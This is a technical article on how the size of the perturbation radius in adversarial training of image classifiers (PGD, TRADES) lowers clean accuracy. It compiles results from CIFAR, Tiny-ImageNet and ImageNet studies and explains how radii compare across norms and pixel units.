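# How the size of the perturbation radius sets the clean-accuracy cost of adversarial training

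## What the radius does in adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, to keep its answer the same when someone makes small deliberate changes to an input. Whoever trains the network first sets a limit on the size of these changes, called the radius or the perturbation budget and written ε. A network trained with a larger radius withstands larger changes but usually labels fewer unaltered images correctly.

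Adversarial training is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err. *Adversarial Robustness*, a conference tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, shows a photograph that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding 0.005 times a certain noise pattern makes the classifier label it "airliner" with 99% confidence, though a viewer sees the same pig. An attacker computes this pattern from the classifier itself, and random noise of similar size rarely has the same effect.

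In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple account of why such small changes suffice. A linear model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Even when ε is small, the sum can change a lot because n is large. For the 32×32 colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a common test set with ten classes, n is 3,072. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable for the same reason.

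### The training objective

Standard training looks for the weights θ that give the smallest average loss on unaltered images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The formula makes no demand about images that lie close to x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker into it:

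$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\Big]$$

The change δ has one entry for each pixel value. The inner maximisation finds whichever change within the radius raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that change.

The bars around δ stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change, and a radius is defined only once the norm is specified. If an attacker changes three grey pixels from 100, 150 and 200 to 103, 146 and 200, the change is (3, −4, 0). Its L-infinity norm is the largest single change, 4. Its L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. The change (4, 4, 4) also has an L-infinity norm of 4, but its L2 norm is √48, about 6.9. An L-infinity radius of 4 allows both changes, while an L2 radius of 5 allows only the first. That L2 radius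 also allows (5, 0, 0), which the L-infinity radius excludes.

Most papers rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so one grey level, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, becomes 1/255. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 therefore allows every pixel value to change simultaneously by up to eight grey levels in either direction.

### One training step with PGD

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so it is usually approximated with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several small steps to increase the loss. Mądry and colleagues' recipe for CIFAR-10 uses a radius of eight grey levels and seven steps of two grey levels each.

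1. Take a batch of images with their labels, and add to every pixel value a random amount between −8 and +8. A pixel value of 100 might start at 105.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Keep only its sign, and move each value two grey levels in the direction that raises the loss. The 105 becomes 107.
3. Project back into the ball, the set of all images within the radius of the original. For the L-infinity norm this means clipping: the original value was 100, so anything above 108 returns to 108 and anything below 92 returns to 92.
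4. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been seven.
5. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and update the weights by ordinary gradient descent on that loss.

In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection, each attack step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

Under the L2 norm, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

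Each weight update holds the altered image fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. Mądry et al. (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, justify this with Danskin's theorem, which says that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the maximising point. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the maximising point only approximately, but the adversarial loss still falls steadily during training.

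How thoroughly the training attack searches the ball of allowed perturbations matters as much as the ball's radius. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that a network trained with a one-step attack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, lost only 0.8 points of accuracy on unaltered images. Its accuracy was 74.5% against one-step attacks of eight grey levels but 3.0% against a multi-step attack of the same size. A small loss of clean accuracy at a given radius can therefore come with little robustness if the training attack explored little of the ball.

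### Accuracy, cost and margin

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within a stated test radius, which need not equal the training radius. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, computing this share exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound and should be reported with the attack used, because a stronger attack might have fooled the classifier on more images. The bound can be loose. At the same radius of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

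The clean-accuracy cost of adversarial training is the drop in clean accuracy relative to standard training with the same architecture and recipe. In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, clean accuracy was 95.2% under standard training and 87.3% under adversarial training, a cost of 7.9 points.

The margin of an image is its distance to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. (One can also measure it along a single direction, such as the direction of an attack.) The margin ties the two accuracies together. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error, the share of images on which some change within ε succeeds, into two parts:

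$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The first part counts the images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, and the second counts those that it gets right but whose margin is no larger than ε. Under standard training, the second part is very large even at small radii. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. It scored 95.09% on clean test images and 8.94% under a PGD attack of two grey levels. So at least 86% of the test images were classified correctly but could be misclassified after a change of at most two grey levels. Adversarial training tries to move the decision boundary more than ε away from each training image.

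### What changes as ε grows

When ε = 0, the only permitted change is δ = 0, so the inner maximum is taken over the original image alone and the adversarial objective becomes the standard one. Standard training is therefore a natural baseline for measuring the drop in clean accuracy at any radius.

Increasing the radius ε only adds constraints. The ball of radius 4/255 around an input contains the ball of radius 2/255, so for any given weights, the worst loss in the larger ball is at least as high as in the smaller one. The lowest adversarial loss that any network can reach therefore rises or stays the same as ε increases.

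This does not prove that clean accuracy must fall, and sometimes it rises. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss and cut the clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which reduces overfitting. Regularisation helps when data are few and the network would otherwise memorise them. It hurts on ImageNet, where networks already struggle to fit the training set.

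The formula changes the image to x + δ but keeps the label y, however large δ is. Goodfellow and colleagues described the procedure as learning from "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". Copying is safe as long as nearby points show the same thing, which they no longer do when the radius is large enough. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may move each pixel value by more than half its range can turn any image into uniform grey. With such a radius, the training set would contain the same grey square labelled as a cat, a ship and a truck.

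### The TRADES loss

Much of the literature on clean cost uses a second objective, TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f(x), y\big) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises the network when its output f(x′) on an altered image differs from its output f(x) on the clean one. The second term does not use the true label, so within the radius TRADES trains the network to match its own prediction on the clean image.

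In TRADES, the weight 1/λ and the radius ε are separate settings whose effects are easy to confuse. The radius sets how far from the image the penalty applies, and the weight sets how much a disagreement within that distance counts. Zhang and colleagues held the radius at 0.031 (8/255, rounded) and raised the weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%, and robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64%. Comparing TRADES results therefore requires both the radius and the weight. The notation also needs checking, because several later papers write λ for the weight itself rather than its inverse.

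### Where the usual radii come from

Most published results use one of the three radii used by the RobustBench leaderboards, which rank defences under a common set of attacks. These are an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and an L2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity radius of 4/255 for ImageNet.

The radius of 8/255 can be traced through earlier papers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that because an 8-bit image discards anything below 1/255, a classifier should not react to smaller changes, which supports a radius of about one grey level. By 2016 Kurakin and colleagues were testing at 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues fixed ε = 8 for their CIFAR-10 experiments, released the code, and invited others to attack the network in a public challenge. Zhang and colleagues evaluated TRADES at practically the same radius, comparing it with the Mądry defence and others.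 Croce and colleagues report that testing new attacks on the public models from these two papers became common practice. When they built RobustBench, they took their thresholds from the existing literature, on the understanding that changes within them should not alter an image's true label. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still lists 8/255, with ten PGD steps of 2/255, among its "common settings", along with an L2 radius of 128/255 and a TRADES weight of 6.

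A radius of 8/255 is standard mostly because it lets researchers compare new defences with old ones. That is a good reason for a researcher to use it, but a weak one for somebody protecting a particular system. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) called changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors caught nearly all of the altered images. That objection has some force, but only for attackers who don't also try to evade the detector.

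### The choice of a radius

Training with a larger radius protects against larger perturbations but lowers clean accuracy. In Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 2 points at 1/255 and 11 points at 8/255. A defender who expects only small attacks can end up with lower accuracy on both clean and attacked images by training for large ones. Against attacks of 2/255, the network trained at 8/255 scored 75.82%, while the one trained at 2/255 scored 79.28%.

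*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of why adversarial training can lower clean accuracy. Two classes of images differ in one pixel, which has the value 0 in the first class and some small value d in the second. Standard training can separate them perfectly, however small d is. Once ε exceeds d, an attacker can turn either class into the other, and an adversarially trained model can no longer rely on the only feature that distinguishes them. Classifying real photographs rarely depends on a single pixel. Some of the eleven points may come from fine detail lost in this way, but some may come from copied labels that are wrong, from boundaries pushed out further than the radius requires, or from training runs that failed to fit the harder problem. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

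## Measuring clean accuracy across radii

To explain why clean accuracy falls, researchers first need to measure how far it falls at each radius when nothing else changes. Most published results can't show this. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* that studies of adversarial training usually use a single radius, 8/255, and vary the method. Measuring the effect of the radius requires keeping the method fixed and training a separate network from scratch at each radius, including zero.

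### Keeping everything else fixed

Architecture, data and learning-rate schedule are easy to hold constant, but the training attack is harder because its step size has to change with the radius. Suppose PGD takes seven steps of two grey levels each. At a radius of 1/255, a single step can move a pixel value across the whole permitted range. At 16/255, all seven steps cover only 14 grey levels, so an attack that starts from the original image never reaches the edge of that range. Sridhar and colleagues therefore set each step to a quarter of the radius, and Salman and colleagues took three steps of two thirds of the radius.

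The number of steps should stay the same across the curve, and one step is too few. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with both 20-step PGD and a one-step attack. As the radius increased from 4/255 to 8/255, clean accuracy fell from 61.85% to 54.42% under PGD but rose from 63.43% to 66.21% under the one-step attack. Doubling the radius is unlikely to have made the task easier, so the one-step attack probably stopped finding damaging changes, as in Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet experiment.

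Some recipes mix clean images into each training batch, and the share of clean images must also stay the same across radii. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 on adversarial images only and another on half adversarial and half clean images. The adversarial-only network scored 79.57% on clean images and 41.93% under attack, while the half-and-half network scored 84.72% and 37.56%. Mixing in clean images therefore raised clean accuracy by about five points, roughly three quarters of the seven points that halving the radius to 4/255 would have gained.

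The radius-zero network needs to be trained as carefully as the others. Sridhar and colleagues describe the clean accuracies of their CIFAR-10 networks as similar across radii, at around 85%. Their radius-zero ResNet-18 was therefore about ten points less accurate than Hou and Liu's, and a small radius appears not to reduce clean accuracy when the baseline is that weak. The measured gap also depends on which robust and standard networks are compared. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models with standard models of the same architecture and reports a gap of 4.8 to 7.8 points at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

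Two training runs with identical settings still produce slightly different networks. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) repeats ordinary adversarial training five times with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and reports standard deviations of 0.08 points for clean accuracy and 0.18 for robust accuracy. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is √2 times larger, about 0.11 and 0.26 points. A half-point gap in clean accuracy is therefore probably real, while a gap of 0.1 could easily be noise. The spread depends on the training recipe, so each study ought to measure its own.

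Reporting error, the share of images the network gets wrong, also helps. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% doubles the number of mistakes, while a fall from 60% to 55%, also five points, raises it by only an eighth.

### Three datasets at five radii

The most useful recent curves come from Hou and Liu, who trained networks with PGD at radii of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 as baselines for a network that takes the radius as an input. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10. Every run lasted 200 epochs with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, divided by ten at epochs 100 and 150. They report one figure per setting, with no spread over seeds, and do not state how many PGD steps they used in training.

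Clean accuracy (%) by training radius:

| Dataset | Network | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.09 | 93.09 | 91.11 | 88.51 | 84.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 95.37 | 94.67 | 93.22 | 90.91 | 86.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.42 | 69.83 | 66.11 | 61.08 | 55.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.38 | 74.54 | 71.43 | 67.18 | 60.24 |
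| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 60.40 | 60.23 | 58.17 | 55.44 | 51.50 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 69.84 | 69.08 | 67.50 | 64.43 | 59.82 |

The radii are unevenly spaced, so the drops in clean accuracy between neighbouring columns are not directly comparable. Dividing each drop by the width of its interval gives the clean accuracy lost per grey level. From 4/255 to 8/255, for instance, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 lost 4.44 points over four grey levels, or 1.11 points per level.

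Points of clean accuracy lost per grey level:

| Dataset | Network | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.70 | 1.45 | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 5.59 | 3.72 | 2.52 | 1.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 3.84 | 3.11 | 2.13 | 1.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.17 | 2.06 | 1.37 | 0.99 |
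| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.76 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.15 |

For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the first grey level of perturbation radius lowered clean accuracy as much as the second did, and nearly twice as much as each of the last four. The early loss was larger on CIFAR-100, where the first grey level lowered accuracy by 5.59 points, about four times the loss per grey level between 4/255 and 8/255. On CIFAR-100, even training at 1/255 caused more than a quarter of the loss seen at 8/255.

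The larger network loses less accuracy mainly at the smallest radii. On CIFAR-10 it lost 9.0 points by 8/255, compared with 11.0 for the ResNet-18, and 1.3 points of that difference came from the first grey level. On CIFAR-100 the whole difference came from the first grey level. Beyond 2/255 the two networks lose accuracy at similar rates on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 the larger one loses it slightly faster between 4/255 and 8/255. The smaller network may lack the capacity to fit even a slightly harder problem, but two architectures are too few to establish this.

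The effect of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 looks larger when measured as clean error rather than clean accuracy. The ResNet-18 got 4.91% of clean test images wrong under standard training, 6.91% at 1/255 and 15.93% at 8/255. Training at 1/255, a single grey level, therefore raised the number of mistakes by 41%, and training at 8/255 more than tripled it. On CIFAR-100 the error rose from 24.58% to 44.38%, which is a larger increase in percentage points but less than a doubling.

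Tiny-ImageNet is the exception, since the first grey level lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.17 points, little more than the difference expected between two runs of the same recipe. Other measurements do not match this. Zhang and Zhu's ResNet-18 scored 72.02% under standard training and 69.42%, 67.06%, 61.85% and 54.42% at the same four radii, so the first grey level lowered accuracy by 2.60 points and all eight lowered it by 17.6. Their networks started from weights trained on ImageNet and took images enlarged to 224×224 pixels, which may explain part of the gap. That explanation does not apply to *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019), where a ResNet-18 with a standard accuracy of 58.2%, close to Hou and Liu's 60.4%, fell to 42.7% after adversarial training at about 8/255.

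That adversarially trained network also scored only 17.3% under PGD, while Hou and Liu report 36.76% for theirs. Something in the newer recipe made the network both more accurate and twice as robust, but the published details are not enough to identify it. On Tiny-ImageNet, raising the radius to the first grey level barely reduced clean accuracy, but that result is too isolated to plan around.

### Training radius against test radius

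Hou and Liu tested every network at every radius, using 20 steps of PGD. The table below shows the accuracies (%) for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in one column and the best result at each test radius in bold.

| Trained at | Clean | Tested at 1/255 | Tested at 2/255 | Tested at 4/255 | Tested at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **95.09** | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | **86.80** | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
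| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | **79.28** | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | **65.71** | **43.10** |

The best network at a given test radius is usually the one trained there. The reason follows from the two parts of robust error: accuracy at a test radius is clean accuracy minus the share of images that the network gets wrong only under attack. For a test radius of 2/255, the split is:

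| Trained at | Clean accuracy | Lost to the attack | Accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 16.29 | 76.80 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 11.83 | 79.28 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 9.90 | 78.61 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 8.25 | 75.82 |

Raising the training radius from 1/255 to 2/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points and reduces the accuracy lost to the attack by 4.5 points. Raising it again to 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 2.6 points but reduces the loss to the attack by only 1.9. Once most correctly classified images have a margin of more than two grey levels, pushing the boundary further away adds little protection against changes of that size, while clean accuracy keeps falling.

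At a test radius of 4/255, the network trained at 8/255 scored 65.71% and the other network scored 65.51%. The network trained at 8/255 had 4.4 points lower clean accuracy but lost 4.6 fewer points to the attack. The 0.2-point difference is within the variation between runs, so the two networks are best regarded as equally accurate at this radius.

The exceptions favor a larger training radius. Hou and Liu's three datasets and two architectures give 18 comparisons at test radii of 1, 2 and 4/255. The matched network did best in twelve, and the network trained at the next larger radius did best in the other six. This is probably because training moves the boundary away from the training images, but unseen images tend to lie closer to it, so a somewhat larger training radius leaves room for them.

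Sridhar and colleagues found the same tendency, but much stronger. They trained a ResNet-18 at every multiple of 1/255 up to 12/255 and tested each network with 20-step PGD. The best training radius was 2/255 for attacks of 1/255, 4/255 for attacks of 2/255, 8/255 for attacks of 4/255, and 11/255 for attacks of 6/255. They recommend "overdesigning", which means raising the training radius above the expected attack radius until validation error starts to climb.

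The two studies conflict at a test radius of 2/255. Raising the training radius from 2/255 to 4/255 increased accuracy from 77.85% to 79.08% for Sridhar and colleagues but reduced it from 79.28% to 78.61% for Hou and Liu. The weak baseline is a likely cause. If networks trained at small radii are no more accurate on clean images than those trained at larger radii, a larger radius sacrifices no clean accuracy and so looks better. Training at twice the expected attack radius is therefore doubtful advice for a well-trained network, although a slight excess does little harm. In Hou and Liu's matrix, training at 2/255 against attacks of 4/255 lowered robust accuracy by 4.1 points, while training at 8/255 did not lower it.

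The choice of test attack affects every column except the clean one. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, the accuracy of the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 dropped from 43.10% to 31.29% at a test radius of 8/255. The advantage of training at the test radius also weakened a little. For the WideResNet-28-10 at a test radius of 2/255, the network trained at 4/255 scored 79.14% and the one trained at 2/255 scored 77.53%, while under PGD their scores differed by 0.01 points.

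### ImageNet

The widest range of radii for full-sized photographs comes from older work. Salman and colleagues trained ImageNet networks at nine L2 and five L-infinity radii to test whether robust networks make better starting points for other tasks. They trained each network for 90 epochs with the same schedule. The training attack had only three steps, so the clean accuracies are more reliable than any assumption about how robust these networks are.

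Clean accuracy (%) after L-infinity training, with the standard network for comparison:

| Network | 0 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79 | 66.13 | 63.46 | 59.63 | 52.49 | 42.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80 | 73.73 | 72.05 | 69.10 | 63.86 | 54.53 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 76.97 | 75.82 | 74.65 | 72.35 | 68.41 | 60.82 |

Points lost per grey level:

| Network | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 |
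|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 7.32 | 5.34 | 3.83 | 3.57 | 2.60 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.14 | 3.36 | 2.95 | 2.62 | 2.33 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 2.30 | 2.34 | 2.30 | 1.97 | 1.90 |

On ImageNet, even small L-infinity radii reduce clean accuracy noticeably. The ResNet-50 lost two points at a radius of half a grey level, and its loss per additional grey level then declined steadily. As on CIFAR, the larger networks lost less accuracy at small radii. The WideResNet-50-2, a ResNet-50 with double the width, lost accuracy almost linearly, at about two points per grey level. By 8/255, the ResNet-18 had lost 27.7 points, the ResNet-50 21.3 and the WideResNet-50-2 16.2.

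The L2 radii, measured with pixel values between 0 and 1, start much lower:

| L2 radius | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 | WideResNet-50-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.79 | 75.80 | 76.97 | 77.91 |
| 0.01 | 69.90 | 75.68 | 77.25 | 78.02 |
| 0.03 | 69.24 | 75.76 | 77.26 | 77.87 |
| 0.05 | 69.15 | 75.59 | 77.17 | 77.77 |
| 0.1 | 68.77 | 74.78 | 76.74 | 77.64 |
| 0.25 | 67.43 | 74.14 | 76.21 | 77.10 |
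| 0.5 | 65.49 | 73.16 | 75.11 | 76.52 |
| 1 | 62.32 | 70.43 | 73.41 | 75.51 |
| 3 | 53.12 | 62.83 | 66.90 | 69.67 |
| 5 | 45.59 | 56.13 | 60.94 | 65.20 |

Per unit of L2 radius, the ResNet-50 lost 5.4 points of clean accuracy between radii 0 and 1, 3.8 between 1 and 3, and 3.4 between 3 and 5. Its column seems to show a long flat stretch followed by a steep drop, mostly because the radii are unevenly spaced. The first five together cover a tenth of a unit, while the last two steps cover two units each. The rate of loss was no lower at the small radii than at the larger ones. Only the widest network lost accuracy more slowly at first, with 2.4 points in the first unit and 2.9 per unit in the next two.

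Any plot with evenly spaced marks at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 creates the same illusion. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 loses less clean accuracy per grey level as the radius grows, but on such a plot its successive drops of 2.0, 2.0, 2.6 and 4.4 points make the decline appear to accelerate.

### Where "near-free, then steep" fits

On MNIST, adversarial training barely changes clean accuracy at small radii but lowers it steeply at large ones. The standard network of Tsipras and colleagues scored 99.31% on the handwritten digits, and adversarial training gave 99.36% at an L-infinity radius of 0.1, 98.99% at 0.2 and 97.37% at 0.3. Accuracy fell by a third of a point over the first 0.2, which is 51 grey levels, and by 1.6 points over the next 0.1. The digits are nearly black and white, so moderate changes to the pixel values leave their shapes intact.

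Hou and Liu's one experiment with text shows a similar pattern. They trained a language model to sort news articles by topic while an attack replaced words with similar ones. The radius was the permitted distance in meaning, so its values can't be compared with radii measured in pixel values. Clean accuracy was 94.2% at a training radius of 0, 94.3% at 0.5 and 93.1% at 0.9. Increasing the training radius from 0 to 0.5 raised accuracy under attacks of size 0.5 from 17.3% to 29.6% while barely changing clean accuracy.

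On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy lost per unit of radius rises with the radius in some experiments and falls in others. The L-infinity networks of Tsipras and colleagues fell from 92.20% to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% at 2, 4 and 8/255. Their loss per grey level rose slightly, from 1.28 points to 1.55 and then 1.74, whereas that of Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 fell slightly. Tsipras and colleagues' L2 networks lost 0.43 points at a radius of 20/255, 3.82 at 80/255 and 16.45 at 320/255. After the first 20/255, the loss averaged a little over one point for each further 20/255. Hou and Liu's WideResNet-28-10 also lost little accuracy over the first grey level, but its losses did not become steep afterward.

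For CIFAR-10, it is reasonable to plan for a loss of one to two points of clean accuracy per grey level up to 8/255, without counting on a range of radii with almost no loss or expecting a sudden drop. On CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet under the L-infinity norm, clean accuracy does not stay nearly flat at small radii and then fall steeply. The same is true on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 classes, where Zhang and Zhu's network lost 4.2 points in the first grey level and about 1.5 per grey level between 4/255 and 8/255.

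### The number of classes

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, while the datasets whose clean accuracy falls most steeply at small radii have at least a hundred. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 give the best-controlled comparison because both contain 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the same size. By a radius of 8/255, the ResNet-18 lost 19.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 11.0 on CIFAR-10. Dividing similar photographs into more classes should leave more of them close to a boundary. But CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, which could also explain the larger loss.

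Two studies tried to isolate the effect of the number of classes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes nine classifiers with different numbers of classes, each trained on 10,000 images in total and tuned to similar clean accuracy. Those with more classes lost more accuracy under a one-step attack. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) kept the images unchanged and merged some of the ten classes into a single "other" class. Going from ten classes to six made little difference, but with four or two the classifier became much harder to attack. Both experiments measured accuracy under attack, so they support the idea that extra classes bring boundaries closer to the images, but they don't show how much adversarial training would then reduce clean accuracy.

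Across datasets the number of classes predicts the cost only loosely. All the networks below are ResNet-18s, though their recipes and image sizes differ.

| Dataset | Source | Classes | Points lost at 8/255 | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hou and Liu | 10 | 11.0 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hou and Liu | 100 | 19.8 | 1.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Hou and Liu | 200 | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Zhang and Zhu | 200 | 17.6 | 1.6 |
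| Caltech-256 | Zhang and Zhu | 257 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet | Salman and colleagues | 1,000 | 27.7 | 1.9 |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 28 percentage points on ImageNet, the largest drop, and by 11 points on CIFAR-10, one of the smallest. But error grows by the largest factor on CIFAR-10, because its standard network made so few mistakes. Going from 95% to 84% accuracy roughly triples the number of wrong answers.

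## Comparing radii across norms and image sizes

In the ImageNet tables of Salman and colleagues, the ResNet-50 trained at an L2 radius of 3 had 62.83% clean accuracy, while the one trained at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, or 0.031, had 54.53%. The L2 model was more accurate even though its radius was numerically almost a hundred times larger. Comparing two radii requires putting them in the same pixel units and then accounting for the norm and the image size.

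### Units

Many training programs rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and also normalise them, by subtracting the dataset's average pixel value and dividing by its standard deviation, which is often around 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the radius, but subtracting the average doesn't, because it shifts the original and the altered image equally.

| Radius | 0 to 1 | 0 to 255 | Normalised (standard deviation 0.2) |
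|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, one grey level | 0.0039 | 1 | 0.020 |
| L-infinity, eight grey levels | 0.031 | 8 | 0.157 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 standard | 0.5 | 127.5 | 2.5 |
| L2, a large ImageNet radius | 3 | 765 | 15 |

All three scales appear in the literature. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, list L2 radii from 150 to 4,800, or 0.59 to 18.8 on the 0-to-1 scale. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give their training radii in normalised units and tell readers to multiply by 0.2.

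Suppose a programmer intends to train at 8/255 but applies a radius of 0.031 to inputs normalised with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each pixel value can then move by only about 0.006, or 1.6 grey levels. Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 lost 11.0 points of clean accuracy at 8/255, but interpolating between their results at 1/255 and 2/255 gives a loss of about 3.2 points at 1.6/255. The programmer would therefore report less than a third of the loss at the intended radius. Testing would not expose the mistake if the test attack used the same wrong scale, because the network would also seem unusually robust.

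Some papers write the L2 radius of 0.5 as 128/255. This limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to the image, though it looks like a change of 128 grey levels to every pixel value. An attacker can reach the limit by changing one pixel value by 128 grey levels, or by changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3 grey levels each.

### When one ball contains another

For any change δ to an image with d pixel values,

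$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The left inequality holds because the sum of squares includes the square of the largest change. The right one holds because, if no pixel value moves by more than ε, the sum has d terms of at most ε² each, so the length is at most ε√d. A change reaches this length only at a corner of the L-infinity ball, where every pixel value moves by exactly ε. The smallest L2 ball that contains the whole L-infinity ball therefore has radius ε√d.

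A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4 and a perturbation within an L-infinity radius of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74. An ImageNet image at the usual 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 4/255 allows an L2 length of up to 6.09.

These inclusions mean that a network that withstands every change of L2 length up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image also withstands every change of up to eight grey levels. The standard L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only up to 0.5/55.4, or 2.3 grey levels. In the other direction, the largest L2 ball inside an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 also has radius 8/255, or 0.031.

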